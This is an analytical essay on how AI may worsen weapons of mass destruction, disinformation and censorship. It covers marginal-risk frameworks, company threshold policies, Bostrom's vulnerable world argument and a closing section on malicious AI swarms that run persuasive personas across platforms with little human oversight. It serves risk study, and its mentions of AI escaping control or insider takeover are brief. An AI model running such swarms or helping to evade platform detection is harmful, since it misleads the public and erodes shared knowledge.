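# Weapons of mass destruction, disinformation and censorship: what AI adds to older harms

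## The three harms and how to measure what AI adds

Weapons of mass destruction, disinformation and censorship long predate artificial intelligence (AI), but many AI safety researchers expect AI to make all three harms worse. Testing that expectation requires clear definitions of the harms and a way to separate what AI adds from what people could already do without it.

A weapon of mass destruction is a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that can kill very many people, such as the atomic bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945. Company policies and laws usually shorten the four kinds to CBRN. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose, such as the story the Soviet KGB promoted in the 1980s that the United States had created the virus that causes AIDS. Misinformation is the same sort of content passed on by mistake. An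 influence operation is an organised, usually covert campaign to change what a public believes or does, and disinformation is one of its tools. Censorship is when an authority suppresses what people can say or find out, whether by punishing them, obstructing them or drowning out the information with other content. China's Great Firewall, which blocks selected foreign websites for users inside the country, was in place long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

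Weapons of mass destruction, disinformation and censorship have little in common except how they respond to technology. A general advance can worsen each of them without anyone intending it. The chemistry that makes medicines also makes poisons, and a network that carries news to everyone gives an authority one place to filter it. Each harm also depends on who holds the technology, and the online textbook AI Safety Book accordingly groups terrorism, disinformation and the entrenching of a totalitarian state together in *Malicious Use*. This grouping hides the fact that weapons and disinformation become more threatening as more people can make them, whereas censorship becomes more threatening as fewer people control information. A policy that keeps powerful AI with a few companies or governments could therefore reduce the danger from weapons but increase the danger of censorship.

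The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models, which are trained on text and write answers to requests. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each of its internal connections counts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first run enormous amounts of data through the model while an algorithm adjusts the weights to correct its mistakes, then train it further on human feedback, partly so that it refuses harmful requests. A refusal can keep instructions from a would-be poisoner, but it can also censor answers about politics. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer cannot recall it or see how people use it, and users can train the refusals away. But *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues,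 2024) points out that the developer of a closed model decides alone what the model may say, while open weights spread that decision more widely.

### Fear, friction and flooding

Most censorship does not involve arrests. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts (2017) divided the Chinese government's methods into fear, friction and flooding. Fear is the threat of punishment, which leads people to censor themselves. The authorities mainly target journalists, activists, academics and people with large online followings, and rarely punish ordinary users for what they write.

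Friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach without removing it. Roberts's classic example is the Great Firewall. Users can get past it with a virtual private network (VPN), but surveys found that only about 3 to 5 percent of urban residents used one. In another survey, only half of urban internet users knew that the firewall existed. Flooding means producing so much distracting material that it crowds out news that reflects badly on the government.

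Small obstacles deter most internet users because they are impatient, as Roberts explained in a 2018 interview with Henry Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*. Such obstacles also provoke less anger than a visible ban, which makes people aware that there is something to look for. When China suddenly blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong, mainland use of the app fell, but Roberts and a co-author believe that the block also prompted millions of VPN downloads. Those users could then also reach Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia.

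Flooding combines censorship with propaganda, the content that an authority or movement spreads to win support. Roberts, Gary King and Jennifer Pan estimated that Chinese government workers wrote about 448 million social media posts a year under false names, most heavily around crises. The posts were propaganda that cheered for the government, but together they also acted as censorship because they buried what people would otherwise have read, whether or not anyone believed the posts. Such posts need not be false, so flooding overlaps with disinformation but is not a form of it. Language models matter so directly to flooding because it is done with text.

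### Misuse, uplift and marginal risk

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system, as opposed to harm from a system that malfunctions or pursues its own aims. A terrorist's request for help with a weapon is misuse, and so is a government's use of AI to find posts that criticize it. A chatbot that avoids a political subject is harder to classify, because its developer may have intended this or the chatbot may have learned it from censored text.

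Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they already had. To measure it, a researcher gives some people a model and others only the older tools, then compares the results. For CBRN and computer attacks, the older tool is typically internet search, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, uses the word to mean how much more harm an attacker did with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. People can gain uplift in the first sense without doing more harm, as when a propagandist uses AI to write ten times as many articles but persuades no one.

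Marginal risk is the risk with AI minus the risk that existing technology already poses, given existing defences. Risk here combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Kapoor and colleagues show why the subtraction matters, using the example of dangerous pathogens. Some people conclude that language models are dangerous because they can give accurate information about pathogens, while others conclude that the models add nothing because the same information is already on the internet. Neither group has measured how much the models change the risk.

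Studies of marginal risk are often called uplift studies, as the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted, but uplift and marginal risk can differ. A chatbot gives a novice uplift if it helps them score far better on a biology test, but the marginal risk may hardly change if suppliers would still refuse to sell them the materials.

### The six steps

To make such judgements comparable, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a framework adapted from threat modelling in computer security. They wrote it for open-weight models, but its steps can also apply to other models.

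1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with which resources. A lone individual and a state agency will go about it differently.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm society already faces without the models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical (spam filters, for example) and legal.
4. Look for evidence of added risk: harm that older tools did not allow, or that the defences just described would fail to stop.
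5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, whether by adapting old defences or by building new ones, some of them with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve and how cheap they will become to run.

A forged news article shows how the steps work. Suppose the threat is a small political group, with a few thousand dollars and no state behind it, that wants to circulate a false story in the style of a regional newspaper in the week before a local election. The number of forgeries in circulation is a poor measure of the existing risk, because the harm depends on how many people read them and act on them. A high volume is not a sign of AI either, since human writers produced the 448 million posts a year. The newspaper can already publish a denial, the platform can remove the accounts that pushed the story, and the law may punish the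 forger afterwards. These defences work the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

A language model makes writing disinformation almost free, but a group still has to pay to spread it. In their assessment of a 2023 study of propaganda costs by Micah Musser, Kapoor and colleagues object that distribution probably costs far more than writing, since someone has to maintain the fake profiles and hide them from moderators. Suppose, for illustration, that the group would have paid a writer $300 and spent $2,700 on spreading the story. Free text would cut its bill by a tenth, so the marginal risk from cheaper writing is small. The risk would be larger if the machine-written story persuaded more readers, or if the group could not otherwise have written a believable article, perhaps because it did not know the language well.

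New defences offer partial help. Developers can mark AI-generated text with a watermark, a faint statistical pattern in the choice of words, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people can remove or forge watermarks and that detection software may be unreliable. If the group runs an open-weight model on its own computer, no company sees its requests. Platforms do better to watch how accounts behave, because coordinated behaviour reveals a network whether a person or an AI wrote its posts. This analysis assumes that running the accounts still takes human labour. If AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can run them too, the $2,700 cost of running the accounts falls along with the $300 cost of writing the posts, and the reassuring answer no longer holds.

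Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in all but one, which dealt with computer-generated child sexual abuse material. They judged the other six insufficient to show added risk, but did not call them wrong. Musser, for instance, had documented that AI made propaganda cheaper to write, but had not shown that the propaganda worked. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, still describes most evaluations as failing to measure models systematically against baselines.

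The framework's designers acknowledge that it offers no way to weigh a model's benefits against its risks and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. Its answers also go out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing a hacktivist and several individual criminals who had used its models against many victims at once, in campaigns that would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. The older finding is no longer safe to reuse, although the two do not contradict each other, because Anthropic's cases involved closed models and a wider range of hacking.

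### Compared with what?

Estimates of what AI adds depend on the baseline used for comparison, and AI developers disagree about which to use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers compare new models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models or competitors' models. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reduce the choice to two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available.

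The post-AI baseline can hide a large rise in danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of some attack is 1 percent without AI and that each of eight successive models adds half a percentage point. Every model looks like a minor change from its predecessor, even though the chance has risen from 1 percent before AI to 5 percent. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and company policy can contribute to it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, describe safety policies that let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. They accept marginal risk as a generally sensible measure but object to this use of it, partly because a company can easily misjudge its rival's model. Open-weight releases make the problem worse because nobody can take them back,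 so each one would permanently raise the baseline for the next.

Some industries avoid having to choose a baseline by setting absolute limits. In American aviation, Ziosi and colleagues note, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, regardless of how other aircraft perform. No comparable figure exists for AI misuse, and it is hard to see how anyone would derive one for weapons or propaganda. The right baseline for judging whether AI worsens an older harm is the level of harm before AI, so a finding that a new model is "no worse than the last" does not answer the question.

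### Three degrees of difference

Marginal risk measures how much risk AI adds, but not what kind of change AI has made, so it helps to sort cases by degree as well. AI may make an existing act cheaper or faster, open it to people who could not do it before, or make possible an act that nobody could do before. This sorting is the reference's own, though OpenAI's safety policy makes a related distinction. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises it, a "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could introduce unprecedented new pathways. That scheme has no separate category for wider access, the change that most worries many people about biological weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international expert who warns that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

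AI mostly lets people forge an article with less work. For a group that could not have written the article in the local language, it widens access. The degree therefore depends on both the act and the person, and one model can make one kind of difference to a state and another to an amateur. The boundary of the third degree, a new ability, is also blurred. Swindlers have always fitted a lie to the person in front of them. Fitting a different lie to each of fifty million voters repeats that act more times than any human staff could, and at some point reducing the work amounts to creating a new ability.

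Each degree requires different evidence. To show that AI makes an act faster or less expensive, researchers can compare the time or money the same people spend with and without it. To show that AI widens access, they need to test people who would otherwise fail and follow them through the whole task, because help with nine steps out of ten is of little use to someone who cannot do the tenth. For an act that was impossible before, the existing risk is zero, so the marginal risk is the whole risk, and there is no earlier record from which to estimate it. The degrees do not rank the harms by size, because an old act that becomes slightly faster or less expensive for thousands of people may do more damage than a new one that nobody chooses to carry out.

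## How safety research, company policies and laws describe the three harms

Researchers, AI companies and lawmakers have changed over time which harms from AI they consider serious enough to plan for. In 2018, a prominent survey of AI misuse devoted one of its three main headings to propaganda and surveillance and none to biological weapons. Most company policies now put biological weapons first.

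*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) followed a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now chief executive of Anthropic. They looked about five years ahead and divided the threats into digital, physical and political security. Political security covered the use of AI to analyse mass-collected data about citizens, write targeted propaganda or manipulate videos. They thought these dangers were greatest in authoritarian states, but warned that democracies could also find it harder to sustain truthful public debate. The physical attacks in their summary involve drones and self-driving vehicles made to crash, not pandemics.

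Brundage and colleagues expected AI to expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of attacks. They thought existing threats would expand because cheaper attacks would let more people strike more targets more often. They expected the typical attack to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

### Three routes to catastrophe

Five years later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) put engineered pandemics first. The paper, written for the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, treats malicious use as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside competitive races, accidents inside organisations and AI systems that escape human control. Its chapter on malicious use opens with the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, in which the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people, and then covers bioterrorism, the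 deliberate release of dangerous AI agents, persuasive AI and the concentration of power. The paper discusses censorship partly under persuasion and partly under power.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about 30,000 people are able to make a new pathogen. They argue that AI assistants could raise that number by orders of magnitude, and with it the risk of a pandemic, by supplying expertise that now takes years to acquire. They treat the chance of a catastrophe as proportional to the number of capable people. If N people could carry out an attack and each has a yearly probability p of doing so, the expected number of attacks per year is N × p. With 30,000 people and an invented p of one in a million, that is 0.03 attacks a year, or about one every 33 years. If AI multiplied N by ten, there would be 0.3 expected attacks a year, or about one every three years.

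The calculation assumes that p stays the same as N grows, which may be wrong. Most people who can do this work today have spent time in universities and laboratories where colleagues know them. Newcomers using a chatbot would not have, so they might be more dangerous on average, or they might be dabblers who give up. N also counts only people who could complete the work.

The second part of the argument is that a pathogen spreads exponentially, so one release could cross the world before governments can defend against it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection and sequencing. They also expect AI to make weapons deadlier, and cite a 2022 experiment in which a modified drug-discovery system proposed 40,000 candidate chemical agents in six hours. These candidates were computer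 designs, still several steps short of weapons.

In their account, persuasive AI does damage more slowly. It can write a different message for each person and hold millions of conversations at once. People may also come to trust a chatbot they treat as a friend, and whoever controls the chatbot can exploit that trust. If many groups have such systems, false stories multiply and people rely on the few sources they still believe. If only a few groups have them, those groups decide what the public hears. In both cases, people have fewer trusted sources and lose the shared understanding of reality they need to solve problems together.

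Well-intentioned efforts to counter falsehoods can lead to censorship. A society overwhelmed by falsehoods might turn to AI fact-checkers, and a government could build one that corrects most common misconceptions but gives false answers about, for example, its own human rights violations. The tool's accuracy on everything else would make the false answers more believable.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that fear of the other two harms could lead to censorship. Governments that want to stop bioterrorists and propagandists might increase surveillance and restrict AI to a trusted minority, which could become an overcorrection that entrenches a totalitarian regime. AI would let a small group watch and control a population without enlisting millions of willing officials, and it could keep a regime running after its dictator's death, when such regimes have often fallen. Hendrycks and colleagues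 call this "top-down" misuse, in contrast to "bottom-up" misuse by citizens.

Their remedies mostly address the bottom-up kind. They recommend better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, research on detecting misuse, and legal liability for developers. None of these would do much about a government that censors, and restricted access could help such a government. They recognise this conflict and call for democratic control of dangerous systems and no more monitoring than safety requires. Their paper shows clearly how safety researchers connect the three harms, but it is a poor guide to how likely each one is, because they set out to ask what could go wrong and accept that some of their scenarios are incompatible.

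### How strong the evidence is

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which draws on more than 100 experts and on research published before December 2025, gives more attention to likelihood. Its summary names eight risks. Four involve malicious use: criminal use of AI-generated content; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; and biological and chemical weapons. The other four are unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs and risks to human autonomy. Censorship is not among them. A foreword by India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentions concentration of power, but none of the eight headings covers it. The omission is partly because this edition concentrates on dangers from AI's most advanced capabilities and leaves broader concerns, such as human rights, to other assessments.

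The *Report* describes strong evidence about the knowledge AI models contain on biological and chemical weapons, but weak evidence about what people could do with it. Models match or exceed experts on many tests of relevant knowledge. They can also supply some tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn through practice and not from written instructions. But studies of whether this helps people do real laboratory work have given mixed results. Testing weapons work directly could break national laws or treaties, so researchers often use harmless tasks that resemble it. Governments keep much of the other evidence classified. Experts still disagree about how much the need for equipment and regulated materials holds novices back, and about whether AI mainly helps novices or people with existing expertise.

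In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help people make weapons of mass destruction, although none of them had shown that the models did.

For influence and manipulation, by contrast, the *Report* finds stronger evidence in experiments than in real-world use. Researchers can test persuasion directly, and one of the studies it lists had 76,977 participants. In such experiments, AI is often at least as good as non-expert humans at changing people's minds. Outside the laboratory, the *Report* finds that AI manipulation is documented but not widespread, with little evidence that it works better than what humans write. Only about 1 percent of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. This doesn't support the idea that AI-generated disinformation is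 flooding social media, though the figure may be too low because it depends on moderators recognising AI text.

Companies have mostly prioritized weapons over persuasion, though if they went by the quality of the evidence, persuasion might come first, at least as something to measure.

### Thresholds in company policies

Large AI developers publish policies that list dangerous capabilities and set thresholds, the levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. The evaluation group METR compared the first such policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that all three covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that acts or does research on its own, but not all three covered persuasion.

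The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets two thresholds for weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the second if it can stand in for one of the few specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. At this second level, Anthropic has in mind harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The policy's other thresholds concern misaligned AI and automated research. It sets none for persuasion or censorship, and Anthropic leaves harms it considers less than catastrophic to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

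Anthropic comes closest to addressing the danger of concentrated power in its threshold for automated research, which it justifies partly by the risk of sudden shifts in the global balance of power. Once AI reaches that threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers prevent even their own chief executives from using it to cause catastrophe. This recommendation is meant to stop a takeover from inside a company, and would not stop a ministry from buying ordinary software to filter posts.

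Google has had a threshold for manipulation since September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and keeps it in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change a great deal. For CBRN weapons, Google has one threshold for severe harm and a lower one for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. It has no lower threshold for manipulation, although people usually fear that propaganda will do smaller harms that add up.

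OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model has "High" weapons capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. At "Critical", it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human intervention. These thresholds can change what a company does. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model.

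To measure how much a model helps with weapons, all three companies compare it with a baseline from before today's AI. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the best AI models of 2023, and Google uses a baseline without generative AI. These choices avoid the problem of comparing each model only with the last one. But when OpenAI and Google decide how much protection a model needs, both can take account of competitors' less protected models, so the baseline can still shift at that stage.

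Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets capability thresholds for both weapons and manipulation. No company in the comparison below sets a threshold for censorship.

| Policy | Weapons | Manipulation | Censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Two thresholds, chemical and biological | None | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Two thresholds, chemical and biological; nuclear and radiological under research | Removed in this version | None |
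| Google, April 2026 | Two thresholds, all CBRN | One, exploratory | None |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Threshold for CBRN | Threshold for harmful manipulation | None |

Company policies may lack a censorship threshold because a threshold marks the point where a model becomes able to do something dangerous, and censorship requires no rare ability. Software that sorts posts by topic can be used to censor them or to filter spam. The danger depends on who uses the software and what laws restrain them, which a company cannot find out by testing the model. A government that censors may also license the company to operate.

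### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the beta version of its framework as one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy. It removed persuasion in the April 2025 version and did not include it among the "Research Categories", which are for dangers that the company wants to understand better before deciding whether to track them.

OpenAI gave two reasons. It argued that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as laws on showing where content came from. It also argued that persuasion does not fit the framework's criteria, under which a harm is severe only if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI would instead restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate influence operations that used them.

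OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk are hard for persuasion to meet. There must be a plausible path to severe harm, and tests must be able to measure abilities that closely track that harm. The harm must also be severe enough, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Propaganda that incited a massacre could be severe enough, but a campaign that made voters a little more cynical every year would fail, because the damage can't be measured in deaths or dollars and people could still, in principle, repair it.

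A harm counts as net new if nobody could previously have caused it at that scale, at that cost or with those resources. A lone propagandist who did the work of a large state agency might meet that requirement, so the requirements about severity and immediacy do more than this one to exclude persuasion.

Outsiders disagreed about the removal. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the removal the one big change he was "definitely not okay with". He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best things about the earlier version because other companies' frameworks lacked it.

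### Catastrophe as the law defines it

OpenAI has since put manipulation back on its list in response to laws. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for a similar document. METR wrote a sample based on the code's third draft, with sections on cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both the Californian and EU requirements, uses the same four categories. OpenAI (2026) said when it published the document in May that the *Preparedness Framework* would remain the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

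The newer document defines severe harm much more broadly, to include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. An attack that killed 100 people would qualify, although it falls far short of the thousands of deaths in the *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic does not use a statutory number in its own policy. It reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses SB 53's definition in a separate document.

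Lowering the number does not bring slow harms into the definition, because the deaths or losses must still come from one incident. Ten years of propaganda, unlike a poisoning, is thousands of small incidents, and no court or company could easily say which of them did the damage. OpenAI therefore has to name manipulation as a separate category, which it describes as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

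OpenAI's document sets out three tiers of increasing danger for each of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It has a heading for manipulation but no tiers, because the company describes its approach as exploratory and considers monitoring after release more useful than testing beforehand. That is a reasonable view of influence operations, but it means that no level of persuasive ability would by itself trigger stronger protections under this document.

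OpenAI's definition of manipulation could cover some censorship, such as the Chinese government's flooding of social media, which is a coordinated campaign to manipulate public opinion. The definition does not cover censorship through fear or friction, such as frightening a journalist into silence or blocking a website.

### Severity or ease of measurement

These texts usually present weapons as a way for a few people to cause sudden mass death, and disinformation as gradual damage to what the public knows. When they mention censorship at all, they treat it as part of a larger worry about concentrated power. One objection to this ranking is that it reflects what is easy to count. Deaths can be counted and dated, but there is no agreed way to measure lost public knowledge or the articles that journalists were too frightened to write. In a related complaint about OpenAI's treatment of autonomous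 AI, Mowshowitz called it a mistake to defend only against dangers one can describe in detail.

OpenAI's handling of nuclear weapons gives the objection some support, because severity alone was not enough to keep them on its tracked list. In 2025 the company moved both nuclear and radiological risks from that list to its research list, even though it believes nuclear risks are probably much more severe than radiological ones. It explained that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and that the need for secret expertise and scarce materials is a major barrier to building them.

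Some effects of persuasion can be measured, however. Google DeepMind (2026) described a test in which researchers record people's attitudes, randomly assign them to an AI that may try to steer them or to a version without AI, and then measure what they believe and do. Nobody could run the equivalent experiment with a real biological weapon. But researchers cannot yet measure whether changed opinions go on to damage an election or produce a public that no longer believes anything. With weapons, the uncertainty comes earlier. A pandemic would clearly kill people, but it is uncertain whether AI helps anyone start one. The objection is therefore stronger when it concerns the harm itself than when it concerns what the models can do.

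Defenders of the ranking can reply that severity justifies it. A pandemic could kill millions before anyone develops a vaccine, and a company with limited staff should prevent irreversible harms first. OpenAI says its high bar gives the worst risks attention in proportion to their size, while other rules deal with lesser harms. Google recommends the same level of security against theft for models that reach its weapons and manipulation thresholds, but it sees less reason to exceed that level for manipulation at the expense of innovation, because the harm comes more slowly and society can defend itself.

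This reply works better for disinformation than for censorship. A newspaper can expose a foreign propaganda campaign, and voters can change their minds at the next election. A government that controls the newspapers takes away the means people would use to notice and correct the damage. Hendrycks and colleagues count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe alongside human extinction, so on their scale the worst form of censorship is as severe as the worst weapon. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also lists "accumulative catastrophic risk" among the dangers of advanced AI, along with the possibility that someone who controls it could dominate the world. A company that ranks weapons above entrenched censorship would also need to show that a weapons catastrophe is more likely or that AI adds more to it, and the thresholds do not establish either.

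## Arguments that AI changes these harms, and the replies

A harm's severity can justify guarding against it, but severity is not a reason to expect AI to make the harm more likely. That claim needs a separate argument for each harm.

### Cheap weapons and the vulnerable world

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In that history, secrecy fails because other physicists rediscover the method, and confiscation fails because the materials are everywhere. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens destroy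 many cities.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the worst crimes, no world authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have widely varying motives. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade.

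Applied to small groups, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some technology will let an individual or a small group kill on an enormous scale using things that are easy to obtain.
2. In any large population, a few people would use it even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they plausibly number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.
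3. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly all of them in advance.
4. Devastation is therefore extremely likely unless one of these conditions changes.

AI is relevant mainly to the first premise because, as Hendrycks and colleagues argued, it could greatly increase the number of people able to attack.

The more damage a single use of a weapon does, the less easy the weapon has to be to make before it threatens civilization. Bostrom considers a case in which five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead produce a biological agent able to kill billions, one release anywhere would be enough to cause a global catastrophe. The argument therefore applies more strongly to biological weapons than to chemical or radiological ones, which do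 not spread by themselves.

Reducing the number of people who want to cause mass death would help little, because nobody knows whether causing devastation with a future technology would take one attacker or many thousands. Suppose the number needed could lie anywhere within a hundred-thousandfold range, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers would then prevent devastation only if the remaining half were too few but the original number would have been enough. The chance of that is about 6 percent (log 2 ÷ log 100,000). Bostrom estimates that the risk would fall by 5 or 10 percent.

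The first premise is the weakest. Bostrom supports it with imagined cases and treats the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, replying in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, had not yet seen a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, poison or hacking. He also worried that very unlikely, extreme scenarios are a bad guide to policy. Hanson can fairly ask for data from anyone who says the world is already becoming more vulnerable. The lack of data is a weaker objection to the hypothesis itself, because a black ball might arrive with no trend before it.

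### Help for experts or for novices

In Bostrom's argument, a person either can or cannot carry out an attack. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson (2020) instead model a biological attack as a chain of independent steps that must all succeed. An actor's chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from almost zero for the weakest actors to near certainty for the strongest. But weak actors are far more common than powerful ones.

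Long chains of steps favour powerful actors because the chances of passing each step multiply. In an invented example, a strong actor passes each step 90 percent of the time, and 1,000 weak actors each pass 30 percent of the time. With eight steps, the strong actor succeeds 43 percent of the time, while the weak actors together can expect only 0.07 successes. With three steps, the strong actor's chance rises to 73 percent, but the weak actors can expect 27 successes between them. The strong actor becomes the likelier source of a success once the chain reaches seven steps. Sandberg and Nelson also find, more generally, that a powerful actor is the likelier culprit when the chain is long, but that weaker actors can quickly overtake it as the number of steps falls.

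AI can shorten the chain without removing a step, because making a step almost certain to succeed for everybody has the same effect. But in the model, when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does most to limit who succeeds, so help with the easy ones changes little. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one stage in developing a new, globally dangerous agent is vastly harder than all the others, and that neither biotechnology nor AI makes it easier. If so, only well-resourced actors who intended harm could develop such an agent, and AI could teach thousands of amateurs a great deal of biology without enabling any of them to do it.

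The same reasoning underlies a dispute about which attackers safety policies should focus on most. In the following example, again with invented figures, AI doubles the chance of success for skilled attackers and multiplies it by ten for unskilled ones.

| Group | People who try | Chance each | Expected successes | With AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 10 | 10% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
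| Unskilled | 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

AI adds slightly more danger through the ten skilled people than through the unskilled group, even though the unskilled group is a thousand times larger and AI multiplies its abilities by ten rather than two. A study that reported only the multipliers would give the opposite impression.

The result reverses easily. If AI multiplied the novices' chance of success by 20, it would add 1.9 expected successes. AI could also lead more novices to try, and a tenfold rise in attempts adds as many expected successes as a tenfold rise in the chance of success. If the ten skilled people each try once, they can succeed at most ten times, so AI can add no more than nine expected successes in that group, whereas the maximum for the unskilled group is in the thousands.

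People who worry most about experts argue that a model probably becomes useful to a trained biologist well before it can guide a beginner through the whole task, so a company that waits for novices to succeed would get its warning late. Those who worry most about novices reply that experts are few and mostly known to colleagues, while novices are so numerous that even a tiny share of them could include many dangerous people. Both can be right if experts are the main concern while models are weak and novices become the main concern later. Trials of AI help have produced mixed evidence about novices and less evidence about experts, so nobody can yet replace the invented percentages with measured ones.

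### Cheap lies and artificial crowds

The argument about disinformation is that AI can write tailored falsehoods cheaply, and that if these persuade more people, the public will be worse informed. Few people dispute that AI has made writing cheaper, but there is disagreement about whether more people will be persuaded as a result.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes one way AI could change these harms. In the paper, a malicious AI swarm is a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue a shared aim while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. One operator could run thousands of these personas, which could join a community, stay for months and test millions of small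 variations to find out what works.

Schroeder and colleagues use Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose human staff ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election, as a comparison. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The agency may also have wanted to spread distrust, so those findings do not prove that it failed. But Schroeder and colleagues think the case shows that cost and speed limited the operation, and that AI could remove those limits.

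A swarm could persuade people by appearing to be many independent people who agree. Agreement is good evidence when people judge independently. If 11 people do so and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time. If one operator runs all 11 accounts, their agreement is no better evidence than that operator's opinion, but readers who cannot tell will treat it as the agreement of 11 people.

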